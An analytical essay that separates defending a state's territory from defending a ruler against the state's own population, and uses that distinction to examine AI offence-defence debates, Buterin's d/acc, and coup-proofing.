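# Defending territory versus defending a ruler against their own population

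## What is being defended, and against whom

Territorial defence protects a state's land and independence from conquest by another state. Regime defence protects a ruler or ruling group from removal by people inside the state. Governments fund both from the same taxes and often use the same army for both, and writers on war and technology tend to call both "defence". Yet the two can affect a country's people in opposite ways. Good territorial defence can keep many states independent of one another, while good regime defence can leave the population of each state with less say over who governs it. The confusion matters in current debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers ask whether new systems will help attackers more than defenders but do not always specify who is attacking whom.

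Suppose a state buys two systems in the same year: guided anti-tank missiles, which the army sets up along the roads from the border, and a network of street cameras, with software that matches faces in a crowd to the photographs on national identity cards. The two systems protect different things, though both are in a sense spending on security. The missiles stop a foreign army from taking the country, whoever governs it. The cameras let the police find out, the morning after a demonstration, who was there, which protects the ruler's position, mostly against the country's own citizens. A citizen who detests the ruler may still be glad of the missiles, but has little obvious reason to be glad of the cameras, except perhaps as a way of catching thieves.

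### State, regime, ruler and population

The example depends on separating the state from the people who run it. *Regime, State, Violence, and Coercion*, a reference page on post-communist politics, follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining the state as the institution through which a ruling elite exercises a monopoly on legitimate violence within a territory, and so extracts and distributes resources there. It defines a regime as a set of formal and informal rules that structure dealings at the centre of power and between that centre and the rest of society. Carleton College's *Helpful Definitions* reserves the word "government" for the individuals in office.

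Everyday speech often treats "regime" and "government" as the same thing, as when a newspaper reports that a regime has fled the capital. This broader usage is more convenient for discussing who protects whom, so here a regime means the ruler, the group that rules with them, and the rules by which they hold power. The ruler is the person, or sometimes the small committee, at the top. The population is everyone who lives under the state, including soldiers and civil servants. An internal challenger is anyone inside the state who tries to remove the ruler, whether an officer, a party rival, a protester, a rebel or a voter.

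States routinely outlive regimes. Fishman (1990) used the distinction between them in *Rethinking State and Regime* to compare the transitions to democracy in Spain, Portugal and Greece in the mid-1970s. In all three, the dictatorship ended but the state survived. The Spanish regime ended without a foreign invasion, so fortifying the Pyrenees could not have saved it.

The nearest established term for regime defence is regime security. *Regime Security*, a textbook chapter, defines it as the condition in which governing elites are secure from violent challenges to their rule, and contrasts it with public security, which a state provides to its communities. According to the chapter, most threats to regimes in the developing world come from inside their own borders. Regime defence is slightly broader because it also includes what a ruler does against peaceful challengers, such as striking a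 rival off the ballot.

### A theory about relations between states

The vocabulary of offence and defence comes from the study of war between states. The political scientist Jervis (1978) gave it its classic form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A navy large enough to protect a country's own shipping, for instance, can also blockade its neighbours. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own, and defence has it when holding land is easier than taking it.

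Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces capable of attacking it. He also asked whether a state does better, with the forces it already has, to strike first or to wait. This second question is about timing, which a comparison of budgets does not capture.

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) expresses the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio is better for the defender, and a contest is defence-dominant when stopping an attack costs much less than carrying it out. An old rule of thumb says that an invading army must be three times the size of the defending one, which gives a ratio of 3 if soldiers cost the same on both sides. *The Impact of AI on the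 Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) repeats this rule but cautions that it does not always hold.

Writers on AI have adopted this idea but left out the territory. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with weak computer security, defines the balance as the comparative investment each side needs to win. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and adds that a shift toward defence makes harms less likely and less severe. The omission matters little in these works because they discuss the balance mainly in relation to threats such as hacking and biological attack, where the victim is usually obvious. But the claim that a shift toward defence reduces harm is not true in general. If the attackers are demonstrators and the defender is the head of the secret police, such a shift makes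 some harms much more likely.

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) goes further and deliberately drops the pair of opponents. It treats society as a whole as the party that an AI system either endangers or makes safer, since releasing a powerful model affects far more people than any two rivals. But its examples of defensive AI include threat monitoring and anomaly detection. Treating society as a single party makes it difficult to record that one part of society may be monitoring another part as the "threat".

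### Two ratios

The remedy is to keep the cost ratio and apply it twice, each time to a named attacker and a named defender.

External ratio = what an invader must spend to conquer the state ÷ what the state must spend to stop the invasion

Internal ratio = what challengers must spend to remove the ruler ÷ what the ruler must spend to stay in power

The external ratio is close to the one Glaser and Kaufmann defined. The internal ratio extends their idea to a contest they were not writing about. Its denominator includes guards, policemen and informers, as well as the favours and concessions a ruler uses to placate people, because *Regime Security* notes that regimes manage internal threats by accommodation as well as by coercion.

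Suppose that the state in the example spends $10 billion a year on its army, and that an invader would need forces costing $20 billion to conquer it. The external ratio is 2. The ruler spends $1 billion a year on staying in power, and removing the ruler would cost challengers the equivalent of $3 billion, so the internal ratio is 3. If the army replaces $2 billion worth of old tanks with missiles of the same value, an invader must bring many more vehicles to get the same number through. This raises the cost of conquest to $40 billion but does not make demonstrations any harder to hold. If the ruler then dismisses some informers and spends their wages on the cameras, opponents have to find safer ways to meet and to support the families of those whom the police identify. Their cost doubles to $6 billion, while the cost of conquest stays the same.

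| (billions of dollars) | Invader's cost | State's cost | External ratio | Challengers' cost | Ruler's cost | Internal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| After the missiles | 40 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| After the missiles and the cameras | 40 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

In this example each purchase replaces something of equal price, so the ratio's denominator stays fixed. If the missiles were an extra $2 billion on top of the existing army, the external ratio would be 40 divided by 12, or about 3.3. The missiles would still be an excellent bargain, because $2 billion of new defence would force the invader to spend $20 billion more. Jervis's question about each additional dollar and Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio of totals can thus give quite different numbers for the same weapon (10 and 3.3 in this case), so it helps to know which one an author is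 using.

A defender's safety depends on both sides' resources as well as the ratio. A defender holds out as long as the attacker's resources are smaller than the ratio multiplied by the defender's own spending. With a ratio of 4 and an army that costs $10 billion, a state is safe only from neighbours that can spend less than $40 billion on an invasion. By the same arithmetic, a ruler can survive with a modest ratio if the opposition is poor enough.

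Real equipment also doesn't divide as cleanly between the two uses as it does in these figures. A mutinous regiment could fire its missiles at the presidential palace, and the cameras might identify a foreign saboteur. The example shows only that the two ratios need not move together.

### Why the internal ratio is harder to measure

Some critics thought that even the external ratio could not be measured, but Glaser and Kaufmann replied that these critics exaggerated the difficulty. Costs are harder to estimate for computer attacks than for tanks. Lohn cites estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by six orders of magnitude. Still, an invading state buys most of what it needs, and its treasury records the spending.

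Internal challengers mostly take personal risks rather than spend money. Someone who joins a march against the ruler may spend only a bus fare, but risks losing their job, spending ten years in prison, or being killed. Soldiers in an invading army also run such risks, but a government has recruited and paid them and can usually compel them to advance, whereas nobody can compel the marcher. Each person decides separately whether the risk is worth taking, and people differ widely in how bad they think a year in prison would be.

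The risk to each person also depends on what the others do. Suppose the police can arrest 500 people in a day. If 1,000 people march, each has an even chance of being arrested. If 100,000 march, the chance is one in 200. The numerator of the ratio, the risk of opposing the ruler, therefore has no single value. It is very high when people expect few others to march and quite low when they expect many, and either expectation tends to be self-fulfilling.

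Jervis used a parable with this structure, Rousseau's stag hunt, to describe relations between states. All the hunters would rather catch a stag together than a rabbit alone, but a hunter who doubts the others will chase the rabbit, and then nobody gets the stag. He thought that states often avoid the worst of this problem because they can survive being let down by a partner and so can wait and see, whereas an individual is easy to kill. By that reasoning, the problem should be much more severe for protesters than for governments, since the first few to arrive in the square may suffer harm from which they never recover.

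The cameras let the police go on arresting marchers for months after a protest. Without them, the police must catch people on the day, so large numbers are a protection. At 500 arrests a day, the police would reach 50,000 of the 100,000 marchers in a hundred days, and each marcher would again face an even chance of arrest. The cameras may therefore remove most of the safety that a crowd used to give, even if they look like a small purchase in the budget.

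A ruler's defenses against the population are hard to measure because a well-defended regime seldom has to show what it can do. If nobody protests, people may be content or they may be afraid. Researchers often use military spending or the number of security personnel per head as a proxy for a government's capacity for repression. Military spending is particularly awkward here because it includes both missiles and riot police, and so combines the defense of territory with the defense of the ruler.

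A country does not have a single internal ratio. Lohn concludes that cyber attackers and possible outcomes vary so much that defining a single offence-defence balance is probably not feasible, or even desirable. He lists insiders as a separate category because their access lets them do great damage with little skill. The same holds for rulers. A colonel in the palace guard might remove the president with forty men, while a crowd outside the gates would need far more resources. Measures against coups (coup-proofing) can make the task harder for the colonel without making it harder for the crowd. Foreign money can make it easier for either of them.

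### Who counts as the defender

In a war between states, it is usually possible to say who is defending, at least by looking at whose land the fighting is on. Within a state, people dispute who the defender is. A citizen hiding from the police and a ruler hiding from a crowd are both defending themselves, so the label "defensive" does not show which of them has a tool. A better hiding place for the citizen, or a telephone that the police cannot tap, makes it harder for the ruler to discover a plot, while better cameras for the ruler make the citizen easier to find.

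Jervis contrasted the position of states with ordinary life within a country, where a person can move to a safer neighbourhood or put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but criminals. This contrast assumes, reasonably for his purposes, that the threat comes from someone like a burglar and not from the government itself. If a person bars the windows against the secret police, the bars get in the government's way, and it may well treat them as evidence of guilt.

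Strong defences can make both of two rival states safer, because each wants to keep its own land and can do so if conquest is difficult. A ruler and their challengers, however, want the same office, and only one person can hold it. They may agree on a procedure for taking turns, and perhaps on providing for the loser's retirement, but if the ruler becomes impossible to remove, the challengers can no longer gain the office.

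*Beyond Defensive Technology*, a short online essay, makes a similar point about technology. It broadly defines defensive technologies as those that preserve the status quo by preventing a change, warning of it or restoring things afterwards. A fire sprinkler is one example. But the essay also imagines a dictator who installs monitoring models on every computer in the country, and subjects who cannot fool them. Research on making AI systems resistant to manipulation is about as defensive as research can be, yet in that case it would help keep the dictator in power. The essay concludes that most defensive technology is still beneficial on balance, because people widely agree about most of what deserves protecting. That seems right for fires and epidemics, but it is much less convincing for keeping governments in power, where people tend to disagree.

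Democracies need regime defence too. In *Domestic Insecurity in New Democratic Regimes*, a case study of Benin, Magnusson argues that a new democracy has to safeguard its institutions from violent overthrow, above all by disaffected soldiers, while protecting its people from crime and the arbitrary use of police power. An elected president who keeps a loyal guard against a coup is engaged in regime defence, and most voters would presumably approve. But democratic rules also give voters an easy way to remove the president. For a democracy to be secure, removing the president must be hard for soldiers and easy for voters. A president who makes it hard for voters as well is undermining democratic rules to stay in power.

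### Independent states and free people

The contest over territory affects pluralism among states, meaning that the world contains many independent governments and none can swallow the rest. The contest between a ruler and the population affects liberty within a state, meaning that people can oppose their government and replace it. Jervis was describing pluralism when he set out what happens if defence is dominant: small and weak states can hold off large ones, or threaten losses heavy enough to deter conquest, and states become more equal in what they can do to one another. Those who expect easy defence to favour freedom, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, need a further argument to show that this pluralism leads to liberty.

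The security of states and the liberty of their people can exist without each other. Two hundred secure states could all be tyrannies. A single world government could in principle hold honest elections, though its citizens would have nowhere else to go if it stopped. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian practices, notes that authoritarian rulers often minimise the constraints on their power and repress or contain political opposition. A ruler can do all of this without changing the country's borders. The paper adds that such practices also occur in states that are not formally authoritarian, so people can lose their liberty even without a dictator.

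A state may thus be strong in one contest and weak in another. It is strong if the likely attackers lack the resources to succeed at the prevailing ratio, and weak otherwise.

| | Strong regime defence | Weak regime defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong territorial defence** | Outsiders cannot conquer the state and insiders cannot remove the ruler | Outsiders cannot conquer the state, but insiders can remove the ruler |
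| **Weak territorial defence** | Outsiders can conquer the state, but insiders cannot remove the ruler | Outsiders can conquer the state and insiders can remove the ruler |

A state that can defend both its territory against outsiders and its ruler against the population adds to the number of independent governments in the world, but its people have little influence over their own. People who favour "defence" in general are most likely to overlook this combination, because it looks like a success by the usual measures.

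Of the four combinations, only strong territorial defence with weak regime defence offers both independence and liberty, but it does not guarantee liberty. Much depends on which insiders can remove the ruler. If voters can do so in elections, the population is free in the sense defined above. If any ambitious general can do so, the government may change often, and the population may have no more say in who governs than it would under a permanent government.

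A ruler with weak territorial defence and strong regime defence is safe from the population but vulnerable to neighbouring states. Foreign conquest may be the only way for the people to get rid of this ruler, and it would leave them with another ruler they did not choose.

Defending territory and defending a ruler are hardest to separate when both defences are weak, because an outside power does not need to mount a full conquest if it can pay a faction inside the country to seize the government for it.

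## The argument that easy defence favours freedom, and where it joins two meanings

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for more enthusiasm about technology and the markets that produce it. A month later Buterin (2023) agreed in *My techno-optimism* that technology had done far more good than harm, but argued that people should choose which kinds to speed up. He named his programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential", because he wants some technologies to advance ahead of others.

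Buterin favours defensive technology partly because it saves lives and property. His other reason is political: he thinks that open and freedom-respecting governments survive more easily where defence is easy. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, put this more strongly. Decentralised, democratic and liberal political structures all do best where defence is easy, he wrote, and where it is hard the likely result is a period of general war followed by rule by the strongest. He doesn't set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes down to three steps:

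1. Where defence is easy, a small group can resist a much larger one.
2. A group that can resist keeps its own institutions.
3. So freer forms of government survive.

### Mountains, islands and grassland

Buterin's main example is Switzerland, where the cantons, or provinces, hold much of the power, referendums settle major decisions, and many people could not name the president. He credits the country's survival partly to good political strategy and partly to the Alps. In a 2024 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, he added that the mountains protected Switzerland during the roughly four years when Nazis surrounded it. He also cites Zomia, a highland region of mainland Southeast Asia that the anthropologist James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. Buterin calls its societies anarchist and says they too owe their freedom and independence largely to mountains.

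His contrasting case is the Eurasian steppe, open grassland with little to stop an army on horseback. He told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that people there had to conquer or be conquered, and that this led to governments most of us would call dystopian. He was drawing on the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts continental powers with maritime ones. As Buterin summarises her theory, an island power such as the British Empire is more likely to value freedom, democracy and trade.

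These cases illustrate the argument but are a weak test of it, because Buterin picked places where rugged land and free government go together. Bhutan is at least as mountainous as Switzerland but held its first general election only in 2008. Britain is also an awkward example, because the sea protected it from invasion while its navy helped it govern hundreds of millions of people overseas who had no vote on British rule. Buterin also observes that Switzerland and the island states are hard to invade but easy to trade with, so trade may explain some of the freedom that he attributes to defence.

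### A state, a citizen or a ruler

Buterin uses "attack" broadly, for anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel they must react to. This covers an invasion, a police raid on a newspaper and, from the ruler's point of view, a march on the palace. The small group in the argument could therefore be a state, a citizen or a ruler, and the argument leads to a different conclusion in each case.

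If the defender is a state, easy defence helps a small state hold off a large one and keep its own institutions, so it stays independent. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, an online essay, notes that some theorists make the same prediction in reverse, expecting the number of states in a region to fall when attack has the advantage. To get from independence to freedom, Buterin needs another premise. It could be that the surviving states are already free, or that free states are in more danger of conquest than unfree ones and so gain more from protection. A government that has to consult its citizens before it raises an army may well be at a disadvantage on the steppe, and Buterin's prediction that hard defence ends in rule by the strongest suggests that he has something like this in mind. But his examples don't establish that free states are in more danger. Switzerland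 shows that mountains can help preserve a free state, but they would also have helped a Swiss dictator keep the Germans out.

In the interview, Wiblin restated Buterin's argument to him in a different form. Some technologies, he said, let a government dominate an area and tax people "into oblivion", while others let people defend themselves and so preserve liberalism and diversity. Here the defender is a private person and the attacker is that person's own government. Buterin did not object to the change, and added only that fewer people would die. This version does lead to liberty, but only if citizens themselves hold the means of defence and can use them against their own government as well as against foreigners and criminals. The Alps mostly don't meet this condition, because a Swiss government that turned on its citizens would be on the same side of the mountains as them. How the Swiss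 organised their defence may matter more here than the terrain.

Zomia comes closer because, in Scott's account, many of the hill peoples had fled lowland kingdoms that wanted their labour and taxes, so the mountains protected a population from a would-be ruler. But the mountains protected whole communities. They didn't help a villager who had quarrelled with the headman, except perhaps by making it easy to leave and join another village.

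Buterin's list of technologies supports the citizen's version better than his geography does. He wants encryption, air filters, vaccines that people can make locally, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else (for instance, prove their citizenship without revealing their identity). Individuals or small communities can use all of these. The technologies also support an argument for liberty that does not depend on borders, because better protection reduces the need for coercion. Governments have less reason to go after people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly, and less reason to invade everyone's privacy in pursuit of hackers if computers are secure. This is a good argument where a government restricts people because it is afraid of disease or crime, but it gives little reason to expect restraint from a ruler who is afraid of losing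 office.

The argument also applies when the small group is a ruler and his guards, facing a very large population. If defence is easy for them, they can resist the population and keep the institutions that put them in charge. The result is entrenchment, a conclusion Buterin would not welcome, and it follows without any further premise about who was free to begin with.

The 2023 essay describes this danger, though not in any of its three geographical examples. Buterin fears that surveillance and AI could let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, hold down an entire country, and that a totalitarian regime might stay in place forever. Researchers call this lock-in, meaning that an important feature of society becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. He starts from a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". An emperor has limited attention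 and must rely on local agents who carry out his orders imperfectly, so opponents have always had some distant corner where they could hide and regroup. Modern transport has made those places easier to reach, and AI may remove the limit on attention.

Distance in the proverb, like mountains in Switzerland, makes it hard for a large power to reach a small one. Yet Buterin concedes that a distant emperor can leave room for "local hegemons to steal and oppress". Such a hegemon is well defended against the centre and keeps his own institutions, which satisfies the first two steps of the argument, but the peasants under him may still be less free than those who live near the capital.

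In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin says that the Russian authorities let a protest happen, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and knock on their doors days or months later. He believes that they used a similar method in the parts of Ukraine they occupied in 2022. If so, a government that spends money on tools to guard its ruler at home also becomes better able to hold territory it invades.

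Buterin also told Wiblin that governments ban American technology partly because they want local products to win so that they can spy on people, and partly because they fear that the United States will spy on them. The same ban can thus protect a state from foreign surveillance while helping it watch its own citizens. Buterin distinguishes individuals' fear of their own government from governments' fear of one another, but he treats both fears as a basis for the same coalition, since both groups would dislike a single world authority. Individuals and governments are much less likely to agree about a strong national authority.

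When he classifies digital defences, he asks how hard it is to agree on who the attacker is. He thinks reasonable people agree about a hacker who breaks into someone's wallet but often disagree about what counts as misinformation. He does not ask this about physical force, where it would be just as useful for telling an invasion from an uprising.

### Lords and castles

Buterin does try to exclude the defence of rulers against their own populations. In his 2023 essay, he prefers defence that does not rely on "large centralized actors", and in 2025 he wrote that he wants defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism".

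The castle is a well-chosen example because its thick walls let a lord with a small garrison defy both his king and the peasants whose grain filled his cellars. Castles were about as defensive as buildings can be, and they were also decentralised, in the sense that many lords held them and few kings could command them all. So it is not enough to ask for decentralised defence, unless this means spreading power among individual people and not just among lords. Buterin says he opposes concentrating power in "a singular elite", but medieval Europe had thousands of small elites, and most peasants probably worried more about their local lord than about the others.

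The word "democratic", which Buterin puts next to "decentralized" in the full name of his programme, does exclude the castle. But if the programme counts only defences that leave power with the people, it assumes free government instead of showing that easy defence produces it. The case that people will be free then depends entirely on decentralisation, understood as reaching down to the individual. Easy defence makes that freedom more durable, because people who already share power can keep it when somebody stronger arrives. This benefit is valuable and fits the Swiss case well, but it is a smaller claim than saying that easy defence makes societies freer.

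Buterin argues against speeding up defence without keeping it "decentralized and democratic", because central authorities are often the source of the danger. His extreme case is a hypothetical future in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. His evidence, however, comes mainly from Covid. He mentions the possibility, still disputed, that government-funded research caused the pandemic, and the years the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Even if he is right about both, these are cases of authorities making mistakes, which is a different problem from a ruler nobody can remove, since a government that is badly wrong about a virus can still lose the next election.

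Buterin's fear of robot armies is more relevant. In his 2023 essay, he argues that the people who must carry out orders are an important check on a dictator who wants to start a war or oppress citizens, and he credits such people with allowing the opening of the Berlin Wall. Robot soldiers would remove that check. The same robots might be excellent at defending a border and need no central authority outside the country to run them. Power would then be decentralised among countries but extremely centralised within the state that bought the robots.

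Separately, he is wary of weapons because he doubts any one country will reliably be on the right side. He told Wiblin that making every island impossible to attack might be good, but warned that someone who starts developing weapons because of the war in Ukraine may see something completely different happening in Gaza a year later. This worry is about which state gets the weapon, so it would remain even if every government were easy to vote out.

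### From safe borders to permanent rulers

A state can repel every foreign army and still lose its ruler to a general, an election or a crowd. The missiles in the earlier example were no help against any of these. Someone who fears tyranny more than war might miss this and draw the opposite conclusion from the same confusion, reasoning that if borders are easy to hold, every government is safe, so nobody can remove a ruler.

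*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post about AI and destructive weapons, comes close to this inference. Its author thinks it is reasonable for the United States to discard plans to assassinate the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, because it could not stop a panicked regime from launching a retaliatory strike. That explains why a foreign government might leave a ruler in place, but not why his own generals would, since a missile aimed at another country is of little use against a domestic plot.

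The inference from safe borders to permanent rulers does hold where internal challengers cannot win without a foreign army, or at least foreign weapons and money, because a border that keeps all of these out also protects the ruler. Anyone who makes this inference therefore has to show that the population cannot remove a ruler without foreign help, while anyone who argues from safe borders to freedom has to show that the population can do so.

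### When attack is easy

Easy attack can also threaten liberty. Buterin argued in 2025 that a world that favours attackers is at constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and establishing themselves permanently at the top. He does not spell out how the protector would do this, but a plausible mechanism is that people who fear for their lives accept a leader who promises to keep them safe. To keep the promise, the leader needs powers to search homes, read messages and confiscate weapons, which work equally well against political rivals. Because attack remains easy, the emergency never ends, and there is no natural date for handing the powers back.

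However, if attack is easy against everybody, it is easy against the protector too, and a protector who is easy to overthrow will not last. He can rule permanently only if ordinary people are exposed to attack and he is not. This is possible, since a bomb in a market kills shoppers and leaves the president in his bunker unharmed. So even the case against easy attack depends on two contests with different balances, because it is hard for citizens to protect themselves from one another but easy for the ruler to protect himself from all of them. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on AI and biotechnology, goes further and says the most important misconception about the balance is that it exists. Naming the attacker and the defender each time is probably enough to keep the two contests distinct.

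The forum post on offence-dominant weapons openly accepts the need for a protector. Its author expects advanced AI to make extremely destructive weapons cheap and thinks defence against some of them is hopeless. Launching two pandemics at once, for example, costs much less than preparing for several. One such weapon in the wrong hands would be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the author rejects d/acc and wants a central authority, expected to be the American and Chinese governments, to keep the most capable AI systems from spreading.

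The author adds that most people might live well under these conditions even if a handful of people held all the power. AI would make goods so abundant that a ruler who cared only slightly about others could keep everyone comfortable. Rulers who cared could also deter those who didn't by threatening to retaliate with their own weapons, much as North Korea deters the United States.

A commenter replied that people also have an urge to dominate others, and that for many it is much stronger than the urge to help. The commenter considered North Korea a perfect example of the abuse that concentrated power leads to. Its government can protect itself with nuclear weapons, while its citizens have no equivalent "gun" to hold to the government's head. This seems right, and it exposes a gap in the original post, which treated deterrence as protection for the weak. Deterrence protects whoever controls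 the weapon, which in this case is a government that is weaker than the United States but overwhelmingly stronger than its own population.

The commenter concluded from this that cheap weapons which favour attack are good for the masses, which looks like the opposite of Buterin's conclusion. The commenter argued that rulers could exploit ordinary people with impunity until firearms let a peasant shoot a knight, and that being economically useful had never been enough to protect people, since slaves are useful too. But the disagreement with Buterin is partly about labels. A peasant with a gun is harder to rob, which Buterin would call defence, and better able to overthrow the knight, which the commenter calls offence. Both writers want it to be hard for the powerful to oppress ordinary people.

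The difference matters with weapons that kill indiscriminately. A rifle can threaten a particular tyrant, but an engineered plague kills the tyrant's subjects at least as readily. If everyone could make plagues, people would have more to fear from one another than from their ruler. The commenter answers that a handful of people may harm the strongest powers but will never defeat them, because bioweapons are slow and drone swarms can stop other drone swarms. That may be true, but harm well short of defeat could be enough to make frightened people look for a protector.

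The founding of the Ming dynasty also complicates the comment's account of history. Chinese armies had used gunpowder weapons for centuries by 1368, when Zhu Yuanzhang, a peasant's son who had led a rebellion, founded the dynasty and went on to rule as an autocrat. The rebels had shown that a population could overthrow a dynasty, but their victory did not make the next emperor any easier to remove.

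*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, another forum post, defends the protector on different grounds. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) Someone who controlled an obedient superintelligence and had no rivals would be safer than any ruler before them, and the author expects this safety to make them behave better and, over time, become a better person. The author's personal estimate of the risk of very bad outcomes is 1 to 10 per cent. On this view, strong regime defence is good for the population because rulers are cruel when they are frightened. This is partly right, because rulers do much of their jailing and killing to stay in power. But the author also attributes past balances of power to rulers' dependence on the people they governed, and to would-be oppressors' limited information and power. A ruler with an obedient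 superintelligence would be free of these constraints. The population would have to rely on the ruler's character, and could do nothing if it turned out to be worse than they had hoped.

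## Why guarding a ruler can weaken the army that guards the border

No ruler has yet had an obedient superintelligence, so autocrats have had to rely on ministers, generals and policemen, who are also the people best placed to overthrow them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process, such as an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them lost power.

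| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed about thirteen times as many of these leaders as foreign powers did, and more than three times as many as the public did, even counting leaders who stepped down under public pressure. Svolik uses "coup" for any forced removal by a regime insider, which is broader than common usage. His 205 cases include the overthrow of President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana by officers in 1966, but also the removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 by party colleagues, who replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev.

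Other researchers get different totals. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a text on irregular changes of power, reports that coups make up more than half of the roughly 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015 in the Archigos dataset. It also cites a list by Powell and Thyne, which includes 245 coup removals from 1950 to 2024. The figures presumably differ so much because the compilers define coups and irregular exits differently, but coups are a leading cause of removal under any of these definitions.

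The counts do not show how dangerous each threat would be if rulers ignored it. Perhaps few autocrats fall to foreign armies because their own armies are good enough to keep invaders out, or because hardly anyone wants to invade. Many of the 205 had probably taken precautions against a coup and lost power anyway.

### How often states are conquered

Foreign armies were a much greater danger to states before 1945. In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, though the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states died violently at some point. States between two rivals were in the most danger, a pattern that Fazal's book *State Death* traces over two centuries. Poland, which lay between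 Austria, Prussia and Russia, disappeared for more than a hundred years after they divided it among themselves.

Such deaths have been rare since 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990 before an American-led coalition drove it out. No state tried again to conquer an internationally recognised country outright until Russia invaded Ukraine more than thirty years later, in 2022. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) treats that invasion as an outlier because such attempts are rare.

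Foreign powers have more often replaced a government and left the borders unchanged. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier regime in Budapest in 1956 without claiming Hungarian land, and Vietnam set up a puppet government in Cambodia after invading in 1978. Fazal counts some of these episodes, including the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, as violent state deaths even though the invader did not want the territory. Whether the invader annexes the country matters a great deal to the population, which may regain its independence if there is no annexation, but much less to the ruler, who loses office either way.

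*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) presents new data showing that attempts to take part of another state remained far more common after 1945 than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945, an attacking state often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Today, it more often seizes a small area, preferably one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and hopes that the other side will not go to war over it.

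Fazal and Altman disagree about why whole countries became safer. Fazal mostly credits a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States and many newly independent states wrote into treaties. Altman thinks that new data greatly weaken most of the evidence for the norm's effect, and that conquest changed because war in general declined. The disagreement matters for predicting how long the safety will last, but both explanations imply that a ruler deciding how to organise an army this year is unlikely to lose the whole country.

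Altman's finding also shows how a ruler's interests can differ from the country's. A ruler who loses a thinly populated valley to a neighbour will probably stay in office, whereas one who loses the loyalty of the palace guard may be killed overnight. A weak army can therefore do great harm to the people in the valley and little to the ruler. But rulers can also be overthrown by their own allies after a humiliating defeat. General Leopoldo Galtieri's fellow officers forced him out within days of Argentina losing the Falklands War in 1982.

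### What coup-proofing costs in battle

Measures against coups tend to damage an army because a coup is a small military operation. A few officers must trust one another, quickly move units from several branches to a handful of buildings, and use their own judgement when something goes wrong. Officers who can do this can probably also organise a good counter-attack. Political scientists use the term "guardianship dilemma" for the problem that a force strong enough to protect a ruler may also be strong enough to remove them.

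Many rulers build a second army that answers directly to them and keep it near the capital. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, examined this practice in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. He pointed out that the second force only has to stop the units that could reach the palace in time, not defeat the whole regular army. But this arrangement can weaken the state in battle, because it splits the best men and equipment between two organisations with separate commanders and often separate supplies. The guard may also have to stay at home while the regular army fights.

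A force that guards the ruler can also threaten him. Syria's president Hafez al-Assad let his brother Rifaat command a well-armed force around Damascus, and in 1984, after Hafez had fallen ill, Rifaat used it to try to take power. Hafez stayed in office, but he had to rely on other units to confront Rifaat's force.

Rulers who promote officers for loyalty give important commands to relatives, members of their own sect or people from their hometown. These officers have less reason to plot, because another ruler might not trust them. But many of the best officers will lack these ties. If talent attracts suspicion, ambitious lieutenants also learn to avoid being noticed, and a general may be in more danger after a famous victory than after a little-noticed defeat.

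Large exercises worry a nervous ruler because they put armed men, fuel and live ammunition on the roads, and bring together officers who would otherwise rarely meet. The ruler's safest course is to make each branch train alone or to keep the exercises small, but infantry, tanks and artillery need to practise together. Tanks that advance without infantry are easy targets for men with rockets, and gunners who have never worked with the infantry may shell their own side.

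Divided command makes it hard for any one general to control enough troops to seize the capital. Units may report to different headquarters, and officers may need permission from the palace to move a battalion. Secret police watch the officers and report separately. In peacetime this mostly causes irritation, but in war a battalion under attack may be unable to get help from the battalion beside it, and its request for reserves may have to wait until someone reaches the president. Officers who expect to be punished for bad news also report good news instead, so the president may make decisions based on false accounts of the fighting.

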